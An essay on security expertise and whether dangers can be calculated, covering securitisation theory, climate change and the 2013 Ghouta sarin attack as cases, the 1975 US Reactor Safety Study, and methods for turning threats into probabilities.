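# Security expertise and security scientism: whether dangers can be calculated, and what expert risk assessment does to political choice

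## What the terms mean and where the argument comes from

Security expertise is the knowledge and standing that people use to say what threatens a society and what to do about it. Intelligence analysts, epidemiologists, engineers, computer scientists and scholars of war and terrorism all have it. Governments increasingly want such people to compare dangers as well as describe them. Berling, Gad and colleagues (2022), in *Translations of Security*, observe that scientists and practitioners now have to compare their threat analyses with one another's and tell politicians which danger to deal with first. Security scientism is the belief that people can measure and calculate threats well enough for the calculation to settle what to do. Risk analysts, political scientists and sociologists of science disagree about how far that belief is justified and what happens to democratic choice when officials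 act on it.

Suppose a government has 100 million euros to spend on protection against two dangers, a cyberattack on the electricity grid and the deliberate release of a pathogen. In a report commissioned by the government, experts estimate that a serious grid attack has a 10 percent chance of happening each year and would kill about 50 people, while a pathogen release has a 0.1 percent chance and would kill about 20,000. Multiplying gives 5 expected deaths a year for the grid attack and 20 for the pathogen. The pathogen ranks first, so the minister spends most of the money on protection against it.

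Three separate claims are in play here:

- Experts can measure dangers.
- Expert knowledge shapes what counts as a danger.
- Assessment takes the choice out of politics.

Each of them can be true while the other two are false. Suppose the experts' figures are as good as an actuary's figures for house fires, the public feared the dangers long before any expert wrote about them, and parliament debates the report for a month and then gives the money to the grid anyway. The dangers can then be measured, but the experts did not invent them and parliament still makes the choice. Or suppose nobody outside a few laboratories thought of the pathogen as a security matter until microbiologists described how someone might make it. The microbiologists have then put the danger on the list, even if the 0.1 percent is a guess and parliament openly overrules it. Finally, suppose the figures are worthless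 and both dangers are old and familiar, but the minister tells parliament that the ranking leaves her no choice, and parliament agrees. The choice is then no longer treated as a political one, even though nobody has measured the dangers.

People often confuse these claims. Showing that experts shaped a danger does not show that they cannot measure it. Doctors chose the blood-pressure reading above which a patient counts as having hypertension, but a cuff still measures the pressure. The claims also need different evidence. Experts' measurements can be judged by comparing their estimates with outcomes. Judging their influence requires studying how a danger came to be named and how money was assigned to it. The claim about politics depends on what ministers and parliaments did with an assessment, and on what they would have argued about without it.

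### Threat, risk and deep uncertainty

FEMA's *Definitions*, a page from the US emergency management agency that reproduces the Department of Homeland Security's 2010 risk lexicon, defines a threat as any occurrence, person, entity or action that has or indicates the potential to do harm. A group that has tried to buy explosives is a threat in this sense. Risk analysis formulas use the word more narrowly, to mean the chance of an attack. The lexicon defines risk as the potential for an unwanted outcome, as determined by its likelihood and consequences. In the example, the risk is the chance that the group bombs a railway station next year, taken together with the deaths and damage that would result.

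Some risk researchers would leave likelihood out of the definition of risk. Morsut and Engen (2023), in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*, report that a definition by Terje Aven is well accepted, in which risk is an uncertain consequence of an event or activity for something that people value. Probability is then just one tool for describing the uncertainty. Morsut and Engen also describe an older division between realists, who hold that a risk exists whatever anyone thinks of it, so the task is to find good measures, and constructivists, who hold that people make risks out of their perceptions and interpretations. Constructivism is an extreme version of the claim that experts shape dangers, and one can accept that claim without being a constructivist.

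In 1921 the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases in which people can know the odds, from the structure of a game or from long records, and "uncertainty" for cases in which they have no such basis. An insurer with fifty years of fire records faces risk. Deep uncertainty is broader than Knight's uncertainty because it also covers situations in which people cannot agree on a list of possible outcomes. US defence planning after the attacks of September 2001 is an example. Jackson (2015) quotes that year's Defense Department review, in which the department accepted that nobody could know with confidence which nation or group would threaten the country. The department proposed to focus its planning more on how an adversary might fight and less on who it would be.

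Not everyone accepts that Knight's distinction should matter to a government. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment. It acknowledged the long philosophical controversy about the nature of uncertainty, but concluded that for policy and decision making, analysts must eventually express all uncertainty as probabilities, whether it is subjective or comes from observed frequencies. There are good reasons for this position, since whoever divides the budget acts as if some odds were right, and colleagues can at least criticise odds that are written down. But writing the odds down does not supply the missing evidence. In the budget example, the pathogen ranks first only if the yearly chance of a release is above 1 in 4,000. Two specialists who estimate that chance at 1 in 1,000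 and 1 in 10,000 would both meet the committee's requirement but rank the two dangers in opposite orders.

### Emergency, routine and the removal of choice

Securitisation is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. In the original theory, an actor declares that something valued, such as a state, a society or an ecosystem, faces a threat to its survival. If the audience accepts this, it also accepts measures outside normal politics. On 11 March 2020 the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, said on live television that the coronavirus threatened citizens, the health service and the welfare state, and announced a two-week lockdown. Berling and colleagues open their book with this scene. They find it more complicated than the classic act of securitisation some would call it, because the head of the health authority, a doctor and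 the chief of police, among others, stood at lecterns beside her and also defined what kind of danger this was.

Riskification is the process by which people come to govern an issue as a risk, through routine prevention instead of emergency measures. Security scholars' current use of the term comes mainly from Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*. He argued that a threat is a direct cause of harm that people defend themselves against, whereas a risk lies in the conditions that make harm possible, which they have to govern over the long term. For example, a government that treats flooding as a risk changes its building rules and drains over decades.

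Corry developed the idea of riskification through a critical reading of work that described climate change as already securitised. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012), a study of global climate debates, supports part of his case. It found plenty of apocalyptic imagery, which rarely led to exceptional measures and mostly advanced a programme of risk management. But it also argues that the imagery makes this routine management legitimate. If so, securitisation and riskification are harder to separate than Corry suggests. The pandemic raises a similar difficulty. Morsut and Engen use lockdowns and compulsory masks to illustrate riskification, arguing that the authorities explained them openly and the public saw them as legitimate. By Corry's criteria, however, a sudden two-week closure of a country looks more like an emergency measure, and permanent stockpiles and ventilation standards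 would fit his concept better.

Depoliticisation means moving a choice out of open political dispute, for example by handing it to experts or presenting it as technical. A familiar example is a parliament letting an independent central bank set interest rates. In security the move is often less explicit. In *Science, technology, security*, Evans, Leese and Rychnovská (2020) argue that policy-makers and technical researchers tend to set aside how ambiguous and contestable "security" is, and that the resulting appearance of objectivity has political effects. The definition of the problem is no longer debated, and the remaining task is to find a tool for it. openDemocracy's *Predicaments of policy oriented security research* describes the same habit in European research funding, where a security problem is assumed to exist and assessing how serious the threats are is outside the projects' scope.

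Securitisation can also shorten debate by presenting an issue as urgent. Many critical scholars have therefore favoured "desecuritisation", or returning an issue to ordinary deliberation, with its transparency and accountability. This remedy works less well against a technical assessment, which may already be part of ordinary administration and involve no emergency.

### Strong and modest scientism

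People usually use "scientism" as an accusation, for example against someone who thinks a brain scan can settle whether a defendant deserves punishment. In *The Rise, Fall, and Resurrection of (Ideological) Scientism*, Baron says people commonly use the term to denounce uncritical confidence in what science can do, and then defends some of what they denounce. He thinks one has to judge the political effects of scientism case by case, and that a problem like climate change warrants some version of it.

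The term "security scientism" is rare and has no recognised originator. Critics describe the belief in other words. Friis and Reichborn-Kjennerud, quoted in Aanonsen's *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (2025), wrote of cybersecurity measures "premised on the belief that risks can be classified, quantified" and so used to manage possible futures. Aanonsen also discusses EINSTEIN, a system that the US government introduced in 2003 to detect intrusions into its agencies' networks. EINSTEIN at first looked for known attack signatures, but its operators later moved towards anomaly detection, which flags departures from the usual pattern of data without a prior idea of what an attack would look like. Officials can evidently govern in the name of risk without believing that they can calculate it, so riskification does not prove scientism.

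The belief has a strong form, in which the calculation settles the decision, and a modest form, in which accountable people weigh the calculation with other considerations. The strong form requires more than a ranking of dangers by size, because that ranking doesn't show how best to spend money. If the 100 million euros would halve the danger to the grid but cut the danger from the pathogen by only a twentieth, the money would save 2.5 lives a year if spent on the grid and 1 if spent on the pathogen, even though the pathogen is the bigger danger. An analyst can include these effects in the model and add injuries, economic losses and public fear, but somebody has to choose how much weight each gets. On the strong view, the calculation would have to supply those weights too.

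The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has official names for the two forms. Its glossary entry *Risk-based decisionmaking* describes an approach that considers only the results of a probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into steps and combines their probabilities. The commission calls its own policy "risk-informed", which its fact sheet *Nuclear Reactor Risk* explains as using insights about risk to focus on the items most important to public health and safety. In a February 1999 vote on a paper defining these terms, one commissioner added material on the strengths and weaknesses of the risk-informed approach and on how calculated risk complements defence in depth, the practice of stacking several protective layers in case one fails (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1999).

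Reviewers of counterterrorism policy take a similar view. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) called the difficulties of a risk-based framework daunting, largely because threats are uncertain, but still saw risk assessment as a good opportunity to provide sound analysis and consistent support to decision makers. It classed some decisions, those about overall balance, as purely matters of policy. Even the bioterrorism committee's demand for probabilities falls short of the strong form, since a committee can insist on numbers as an input without holding that they determine the decision.

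So most published defences of quantification are modest, and an argument against the strong form does not refute them. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, which argues for modernising terrorism risk assessment as US priorities and resources shift, uses the term "risk-based" counterterrorism. Outside the nuclear field, "risk-based" can mean either that officials take the numbers into account or that they must follow them. Even when analysts have modest intentions, a minister who has only one ranking and nobody to question it may treat it as final. The assessment has then taken a choice out of politics, although none of the assessors believed that it should.

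### Where the argument comes from

Until the 1980s scholars mostly tied security to the state, its territory and its armed forces. According to Berling and colleagues, some of them then began to study security in areas such as the environment, immigration and religion. In the 1990s the Copenhagen School, whose best-known members are Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, asked how an issue becomes a security issue. Its answer, the theory of securitisation, is built on the speech act, an utterance that, like a promise, does something as well as describing something. Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, of the Paris School, objected that the theory drew attention to spectacular declarations and away from the daily work of police, customs officers and border guards. Huysmans calls the routine collection and processing of data "little security nothings".

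In the Copenhagen account, an expert is a speaker or the authority whom a speaker cites, while in the Paris account the expert is more likely to be a professional who has used databases and categories to sort people into the risky and the harmless before any minister speaks. Securitisation theory has since split into many versions, and Vuori (2025) sees a main dividing line between work on the causes of securitisation and work on its effects.

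Sociologists and anthropologists came to the politics of danger through the study of risk. In 1982, Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky stressed that societies make political choices about which dangers to attend to. Ulrich Beck tied the power of risk management to the development of industrial society, and later distinguished calculable risk from "manufactured uncertainties". Sociologists of science had spent decades studying how scientific knowledge and political order shape each other, but they were slow to study security. Wiebe Bijker urged them to do so in an address in late 2001, prompted by that year's attacks, but Evans and colleagues judge that interest stayed low, if fairly constant, over the following two decades.

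Governments were giving them plenty to study. According to the Stimson Center, President George W. Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences after the attacks for the best available science on the causes and dynamics of terrorism, and the new Department of Homeland Security then set up research centres at universities. The president's request gave the scientists standing as well as work. How experts gain such standing became a separate subject of study.

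Berling and Bueger (2015) brought the two fields together in *Security Expertise*, which its publisher calls the first systematic study of the subject. Its chapters cover topics from think tanks and military research to Lisa Stampnitzky's account of how terrorism "resists expertise", and include a defence of security by Thomas Osborne. In 2017 the journal *Geoforum* devoted an issue to the theme. In *Science and security expertise*, the issue's editors, Rychnovská, Pasgaard and Berling (2017), wanted to challenge the idea that science and expertise are free of politics. Another article in the issue, *Unfolding scientific expertise and security in the changing governance of Ecosystem Services* (2017), used publication data and a survey to trace how leading natural scientists present the loss of ecosystems as an existential threat to human security, and so justify measures to reverse it. The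 study concerns how the loss became a security matter, and the loss may be as serious as these scientists believe.

Few of these writers want to discredit experts. Berling and colleagues think that academic disciplines make themselves vulnerable to populist attack when they claim authority by policing their own boundaries, and they hope that more open disagreement between disciplines would help restore respect for science. *Expertise in the Age of Post-Factual Politics*, by Berling and Bueger and also in *Geoforum*, looks for ways academics might respond to the same pressure. Fewer studies examine whether the experts' numbers are any good. Jarvis (2023) surveyed critical studies of terrorism and found more willingness to engage with numbers than the field's reputation would suggest, but most of that engagement was limited and fragmentary, with figures used as illustrations. Evidence about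 the quality of the numbers comes mainly from the people who produce them and the committees that review them.

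## How expert claims about danger gain authority

Expert assessments start with a claim that something is dangerous, but officials act on only a few of these claims. The claims they act on have usually gone through four steps: someone with standing names the threat, researchers produce data and categories about it, institutions adopt the claim, and later analysts take it as given.

In the early 1970s, for example, politicians and researchers in the United States began to describe bombings, hijackings and kidnappings as a single threat, terrorism. These acts were old, and officials had long dealt with them under other headings, such as crime or insurgency. After Palestinian gunmen killed eleven members of the Israeli team at the 1972 Munich Olympics, President Nixon set up a cabinet committee to combat terrorism. A claim like this fails if the speaker has no standing with the audience, or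 if the audience rejects the description. This one partly failed internationally. UN members have never agreed on a comprehensive legal definition of terrorism, in part because they disagree about whether it should cover armed struggle against an occupier.

Researchers then need something to count. The RAND Corporation, a US think tank, compiled a chronology of international terrorist incidents going back to 1968. Anyone compiling such a list must decide whether to include a failed hijacking, a threat telephoned to an embassy or an attack on off-duty soldiers, and those decisions can affect whether incidents appear to increase or decrease. The count would be unreliable if two teams applying the same rules to the same newspapers produced very different lists.

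When institutions adopt a category of danger, they create jobs, budgets and legal duties around it. A parliament can prevent this by refusing the money, and a rival department can do so by challenging the evidence or the people who produced it. The outcome depends only partly on the merit of the claim, since a well-founded warning can fail because the budget has already gone elsewhere, and a minister who needs something to announce can accept a poor one.

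Years after a dataset of terrorist incidents is compiled, a doctoral student downloads it to study what causes terrorism, without asking whether the incidents belong together. To reopen that question, somebody would have to go back to the original records and show, for instance, that the list mixes events with unrelated causes. This work is slow and brings few rewards. A mistaken category also becomes harder to correct the longer it is used, because a new definition would spoil comparisons with earlier decades.

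### Where standing comes from

Securitisation theory makes the speaker's authority a condition for a claim of danger to succeed. Trine Villumsen Berling (2011), in *Science and Securitization*, described three ways science can enter this process. A scientist can speak as an authority. A politician with no scientific standing can cite a scientific fact, as when a minister quotes an epidemiologist's forecast. In what Berling called objectivation, a scientific statement can become so well accepted that people stop debating the issue, and opponents have no dramatic claim to object to.

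Berling's *Bourdieu, International Relations and European Security* treats European security after the Cold War as a case that scholars would understand better with the concepts of the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. Bourdieu described science, politics and the arts as fields in which people compete for standing under each field's own rules. A chemist's reputation among other chemists may count for a lot in a defence ministry, or for nothing if the ministry has its own chemists. The theory also applies to the people who use it. Gengnagel, Schmidt-Wellenburg and Lebaron (2025) point out in *Governing (by) Expertise* that sociology's independence is always relative, because the forces that sociologists analyse also shape their discipline.

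Didier Bigo also worked with Bourdieu's idea of a field, but he studied police officers, intelligence analysts, soldiers and border officials. They compete for budgets and missions, and each organisation gains when the dangers it can handle rank highest. After the Cold War, armies and intelligence services needed new tasks while police forces increasingly worked across borders, and all three turned to migration, organised crime and terrorism. These professionals' claims carry weight partly because they hold information outsiders cannot see. In an article written soon after the 2005 London bombings, Bigo questioned the view that worldwide cooperation among security professionals was the only efficient answer to such attacks.

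Bigo's account is a good reason to check the claims of people who would benefit from them, but it doesn't show that those claims are wrong. Firefighters also gain from public fear of fire. Showing distortion would require evidence such as an agency repeatedly raising its estimates of a threat while attacks and plots declined.

Allan (2017) argues in *Second Only to Nuclear War* that most accounts of science in securitisation, including Berling's, are too static because they start from scientists who already have authority. He follows the political scientist Ole Jacob Sending, who argues that people build authority in the course of political contests. Scientists who describe a danger that only they can observe also create a need for their own advice. Ministers had little reason to consult climate modellers until someone told them that greenhouse gases might disrupt harvests. This is plausible,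 but it can't be the whole explanation, since ministers would hardly have listened to such a warning from people with no scientific position.

Stampnitzky (2023), in *Rethinking the "crisis of expertise"*, defines expertise as the outcome of an alliance between people who produce knowledge, a problem, and a way of intervening in it, rather than as a quality of a person. For example, an anthropologist who knows the villages of a war zone well has expertise while the government is trying to win the villagers over. If the government decides instead to find and kill individual militants, the anthropologist is no longer an expert in Stampnitzky's sense, despite knowing as much as before.

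Stampnitzky argues that US policy on irregular political violence changed in this way. Counterinsurgency belonged to what she calls the social regime of expertise, in which experts tried to discipline troublesome people and integrate them into society. From the 1970s this regime came under pressure, and alliances that aimed to identify and exclude threatening people partly displaced it. In her account, terrorism experts and the problem of terrorism emerged together. The rehabilitation of criminals declined in a similar way.

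Stampnitzky rejects the common view that expertise in general is in crisis. Experts on security, surveillance and markets gained influence while experts on society lost it. Opinion polls about trust in experts can miss this shift, because much expertise is used in routine administration. Stampnitzky deliberately stays neutral on whether any of this knowledge is valid. Her account can help explain why counterterrorism displaced counterinsurgency, but she doesn't try to establish whether the change reduced violence.

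### What numbers add

Baele, Balzacq and Bourbeau (2018), in *Numbers in Global Security Governance*, attribute three functions to numbers in security. According to Jarvis's (2023) summary in *Counting Security in the Vernacular*, numbers shape how audiences perceive an issue, make it more or less political, and set international standards. Under one common standard, for example, a conflict counts as a war only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, so a conflict with 990 is left off lists of wars. Numbers can make an issue less political, as when a risk score ends an argument between departments. They can also make it more political, as when Iraq Body Count, a project that tallies deaths in the Iraq war, gave critics of the war figures to use in their arguments.

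Most research on these functions concerns officials and experts. Jarvis studied how other people use numbers in transcripts of eight online discussions from June and July 2021. In them, 43 students from 12 universities and colleges in England and Wales talked about Prevent, the British government's programme against radicalisation. The students brought up numbers without being asked about them. Some did so to make a threat sound large. Others used numbers to challenge official or media accounts, such as the student who compared deaths from terrorism with deaths from cancer and complained about the coverage terrorism gets. One student doubted that the number of attacks was a fair test of counterterrorism, because "you only see the system failing".

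The students worried more that official figures were incomplete than that they were false, and they generally assumed that someone could, in principle, count or estimate the danger correctly. But they seldom gave precise figures of their own. One said it had "been shown" that Muslims were no more likely than other people to become terrorists, but did not say who had shown it. So people may reject an official number while still believing the threat can be measured, and the claims they replace it with may be no better supported. The participants were volunteers who knew the findings would go to an official review of Prevent, and this may have attracted critics of the programme. Jarvis does not claim that they represent students or the public.

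### Climate change as a threat to survival

Climate scientists won the attention of governments in 1988 with a forecast made nine years earlier. In 1979, a US National Academy of Sciences group estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. Allan traces the debate from that report to a June 1988 conference in Toronto, whose final statement warned that the consequences could be "second only to a global nuclear war".

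Governments acted on climate change even though the forecast of warming had not become more precise. The main reports of 1983, 1985 and 1988 all repeated the earlier range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C. This suggests that the standard explanation for experts' influence is incomplete. It holds that a network of experts, or epistemic community, reduces uncertainty until governments can see where their interests lie.

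Scientists' models became more realistic in those years, and by 1985 they had worked out that other gases, such as methane, accounted for about half of the existing warming, so the equivalent of doubled carbon dioxide could arrive as early as 2030. These advances made scientists more confident and more willing to speak out, although Allan finds that the press and politicians took little notice of the new date. The effects of warming on harvests, coasts and states remained very uncertain.

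People drew opposite conclusions from that uncertainty. In 1983 the economist Thomas Schelling, writing for a National Academy committee, argued that societies had long adjusted to changes in climate and that most rich countries would manage. Largely because of his analysis, the committee advised against strong immediate action. In a report the same year, the US Environmental Protection Agency argued that people can adapt only to changes they see coming, and that unexpected ones could be catastrophic. The agency considered a cost-benefit comparison of prevention and adaptation "little more than guesswork". The two sides disagreed about how well societies cope with surprises, so a better temperature forecast would not have settled the dispute.

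After scientists meeting at Villach, Austria, called for a climate treaty in 1985, the US Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the scientists' report. The Reagan administration preferred a scientific body led by government representatives.

Participants at Toronto described humanity as conducting an experiment with the atmosphere, warned that societies might be unable to adapt to unanticipated changes, and called for a 20 percent cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2005. They presented no new hard evidence and no estimate of costs and benefits. They readily compared climate change with nuclear war because scientists had debated nuclear winter in the early 1980s, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and destroy harvests. Scientists were surer than before that warming was coming, but they presented its consequences as more uncertain and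 more frightening. Later that year the European Commission quoted the Toronto statement at length, and in December the UN General Assembly endorsed the creation of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

Allan makes a strong case that shrinking uncertainty cannot explain the timing. His evidence that the language of security made the difference is weaker. He shows that later documents repeated the Toronto phrases, but in 1988 there were also floods on the Rhine, the hottest and driest US summer since the 1930s, and testimony to Congress by the climate modeller James Hansen that warming was already having effects. A government that had decided to act for those reasons might have quoted the Toronto statement too. The language also had limited results, since governments created institutions but took no emergency measures, and Allan doubts similar appeals would do better today.

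### Rival experts after the sarin attack

On 21 August 2013, someone fired rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin into Ghouta, an area of Damascus. Governments needed to know within days what had happened, and they had too many experts to choose from. Leander's *Essential and Embattled Expertise* follows the chemists, weapons specialists, doctors, lawyers and amateurs who offered answers and often disagreed with others in their own profession.

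Even the counts of the dead differed. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières counted 355 deaths in its work on the ground, while the US government reported 1,429. The journalist Seymour Hersh later reported that CIA analysts had used a computer system to search more than a hundred YouTube videos for images of the dead, and had extrapolated from those. The two figures need not contradict each other, because a charity can count only the deaths its contacts know about. But the American figure looked more exact, even though it was an extrapolation.

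Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said the attack was a fabrication. His argument seems to have rested largely on the work of Agnes Mariam de la Croix, a Carmelite nun, who believed people had uploaded the videos before the reported time of the attack. She had misunderstood how YouTube dates its videos. Leander thinks the nun's analysis would have had little influence if the Russian foreign ministry had not taken it up, and that the charity's count might have had far more if US intelligence had used it. She therefore objects to the idea that open debate will sort good experts from bad, because some participants have government backing.

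The UN sent an inspection team led by experienced officials from international organisations. Its report ran to 40 pages, 31 of them scientific appendices. According to Leander, the report's analysis of the rockets' flight paths pointed to Mount Qassioun, which the government held. President Putin called the report "utter nonsense". Theodore Postol, a weapons specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied the UN's photographs with colleagues and also rejected the flight paths, because he thought the improvised rockets were unlikely to fly more than two kilometres.

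Leander concludes that experts in such disputes also influence which questions get asked. A lawyer asks who is responsible, a migration scholar asks what will happen to the displaced, and a strategist asks how the attack affects the balance between government and opposition. A government that consults one of them also adopts that expert's question, and being consulted raises the expert's standing for the next dispute. In *Essential and Embattled Expertise*, Leander welcomes the fact that expertise is both essential and contested, and argues that only constant challenge can keep experts' role in check.

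People who challenged the claims did expose some errors in this case. Anyone who knew how YouTube dates its videos could refute the nun's claim. A spokesman for the US director of national intelligence corrected the impression that the United States had watched the attack in real time. In February 2014 the UN's commission of inquiry on Syria concluded that the attackers probably had access to the Syrian army's chemical stockpile. Governments continued to dispute who was responsible, but by then some of the early claims were much harder to defend.

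### Whether a constructed danger can be real

Showing that experts constructed a danger does not show that the danger is unreal or exaggerated, because true and false claims alike need people to state them and institutions to spread them. The scientists at Toronto described global warming with imagery borrowed from the Cold War, and the warming has continued. The false claim that the Ghouta videos were fakes also had a social history, involving a nun, a foreign ministry and a receptive press.

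The history of how a claim gained authority can still weaken it if it shows that people would have accepted the claim whatever the evidence. An agency might, for example, report a growing threat in years with many attacks, because there were many, and in years with few, because the enemy must be preparing something. We would then learn nothing about the threat from its reports, although the threat might be real. The climate scientists, by contrast, changed their estimate of how soon the equivalent of doubled carbon dioxide could arrive when they learned how much methane and other gases contributed.

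Someone can accept the forecast of 3°C, which was open to measurement, and still reject the comparison with nuclear war, which was a judgement about how bad the results would be. Classifying people raises a further problem, because using a category can change the figures. If teachers learn to look for radicalisation, they will report more of it, even if their pupils' opinions stay the same. The rise in reports is then poor evidence that radicalisation has increased, but some of the pupils may still be planning violence.

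Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two sociologists of science, worried that their discipline had made technical knowledge too hard to defend. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) they divided the discipline's history into waves. Scholars of the second wave had shown that scientific facts have a social history and that people without formal qualifications often know things that scientists miss. A standard example is the sheep farmers of Cumbria in north-west England, who understood their hills and flocks better than the scientists who advised them after the Chernobyl accident. Collins and Evans accepted this, but saw that it left a "problem of extension", which is how far the right to take part in a technical decision should extend if experts need not have formal qualifications.

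Collins and Evans argued that participation in technical decisions should extend as far as relevant competence does. Some people can contribute to a field, as a working rocket engineer can. Others cannot do the work but can discuss it competently with those who do, and most people can do neither. Farmers with relevant experience therefore belong in the technical discussion, but a celebrity does not qualify by having strong opinions. Collins and Evans treated the political part of a decision separately and held that everyone has the same right to be heard on it.

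Critics of Collins and Evans reply that it is rarely clear at the start of a dispute who is competent to settle it. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law whom Leander quotes, observed that expertise often "does not pre-exist the disputes the expert is summoned to settle". People disagreed, for example, about whether Ghouta called mainly for chemists, rocket engineers or people who had been there. Leander also wants to tell expertise from hoax, but doubts that ever finer classifications of experts can do it. She thinks this requires the criticism that Collins and Evans hoped to move beyond, including criticism of who has money, technology and official backing.

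In *Assembling credibility*, written against the background of the "post-truth" debate, Aradau and Huysmans treat the validity of a knowledge claim as a matter of practices that combine credits, credentials and disputes. This describes well how an expert comes to be believed. But the nun's analysis also gained credibility for a while, so we need some way to say that a credible claim is mistaken. Leander herself writes that some of the experts on Ghouta were more wrong than others, which she could not say if the validity of their claims were only a matter of contestation.

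The two sides are therefore closer than their labels suggest. Collins and Evans's criteria would rightly exclude the nun from a technical discussion of video data, but they would not settle the argument between Postol and the UN team, since both were competent. Settling that argument requires looking at the range of the rockets.

Secrecy is a bigger problem for their defence, because outsiders cannot easily judge the competence of people whose evidence they are not allowed to see. The UN inspectors published their methods and photographs, so Postol could use the photographs to argue against them. The White House referred vaguely to technical surveillance, and Leander found that its claims met almost no criticism.

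## How a danger is turned into a number

Officials usually want to know how dangerous a threat is. Insurers can calculate the risk of house fires from their records, but most of the dangers that worry security officials have happened rarely or never, so analysts need other ways to produce a number. They may use event trees, expert elicitation, matrices of likelihood and impact, or a score that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence.

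### Event trees and the 1975 reactor study

An event tree starts with one thing going wrong and branches wherever a safety system might work or fail. Suppose a cooling pipe in a nuclear reactor breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and when it does, the containment building lets radioactive material escape one time in 10. Multiplying along the branch gives one release in a million years of operation. A fault tree starts from a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

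To draw these trees, analysts need a list of the events that could start an accident, detailed knowledge of the plant and a failure rate for each part. They also need to know whether the failures are independent, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose that power cuts cause half of the emergency cooling failures and that each of these power cuts also makes the containment fail, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A release then happens about 5.5 times in a million years instead of once, although the emergency cooling fails no more often than before.

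The method became prominent through the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Atomic Energy Commission began in 1972 and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published in 1975. A 1957 study had estimated the worst consequences of a large reactor accident, but experts did not then think its probability could be estimated. Experience could not supply the probability either, because even by 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for only about 300 reactor-years, with no meltdown. That record makes a meltdown rate much above 1 in 100 a year unlikely, but it is too short to show whether the rate is closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to the study, explains that the team adapted its event trees from the decision trees that businesses used. The team left out the decisions because a reactor's safety systems are largely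 automatic.

The study also had a political purpose. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short account by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, some officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power, wanted to prove that reactors were safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Saul Levine of the commission's staff directed the study, which took three years and cost $3 million. The press release for the final report put the chance that a reactor accident would kill a person living near a plant at one in five billion a year.

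After complaints from Congress, the regulator appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis that included past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound but said that the study greatly understated its margins of error. They could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low. The study had dealt inadequately with common-cause failures, which would make the estimates too low, but it had also ignored operators' ability to improvise, as they did during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant, which would make the estimates too high. The group added that no set of trees can be mathematically complete, so analysts can only try to show that whatever they have left out is small.

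The study's defenders had pointed to 50 comparisons in which the observed failure rate was within a factor of four of the predicted one. Lewis and colleagues noted that these were for simple things such as meters and switches, where the failure of a single component, with a known rate, determined the result. The comparisons are good evidence about switches but little evidence that analysts can correctly combine thousands of parts into a probability of meltdown. For example, the study found that earthquakes added little to the risk, partly because it used an incorrect method to calculate the chance of several systems failing together. Other researchers, using different assumptions, found that earthquakes might matter a good deal.

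Some thought the final figures were too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compared the group's findings with those of the Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research body, and concluded that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high. It also concluded that the error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13, so the study's defenders and its official critics agreed that its figures were less precise than claimed.

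In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and said that it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. Chilk (1979), in *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, told the staff to distribute the study only with the critical review and the new policy statement. The staff had also checked how they had used the study, and found that it had played a substantive role in only a few licensing matters and that three uses of it needed reconsideration. Lewis (1979), a commission lawyer who had no part in the critical review, sent these results to a licensing appeal board.

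Two months after the policy statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident involved a small loss of coolant and mistakes by operators, both of which the study had named as important contributors to risk. Official inquiries then called for more use of risk assessment, and the method revived. It had already helped engineers find and correct a check valve weakness that contributed most to the chance of a meltdown in one type of reactor. An event tree can therefore show engineers what to repair even when its final probability is unreliable. That is a good argument for the regulator's "risk-informed" policy, but not for the figure of one in five billion.

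### Asking experts for probabilities

When analysts have no failure rates to put on the branches, they ask specialists to estimate them. In a careful elicitation, the analysts first define the event so precisely that everyone would agree afterwards whether it had happened. "A serious attack on the grid" is too vague, but "an attack that cuts power to at least 100,000 homes for 24 hours before the end of next year" would do. The specialists give their probabilities separately, so that the most senior person doesn't sway the rest. They then explain their reasons to one another and revise their answers. Some analysts also ask test questions with known answers and give more weight to the specialists who do well on them.

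Lewis and colleagues defended the use of such judgements. They gave the example of a racehorse's starting odds, which are only the opinions of handicappers and the betting public but agree remarkably well with the results over many races. Bettors, however, see the result within minutes and lose money when they are wrong, whereas a specialist who estimates the chance of a pathogen release may never find out whether the estimate was any good.

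The analysts must also choose how to combine the answers, and this choice can decide the result. In the earlier budget example, the pathogen ranks above the grid attack only if the yearly chance of a release is above 1 in 4,000. Suppose one specialist says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in 20,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 1,900, so the pathogen ranks first. The geometric average of the same estimates, which many analysts prefer when estimates differ by large factors, is about 1 in 4,500, so the grid attack ranks first. The minister would probably never learn that the analysts had a choice of averages.

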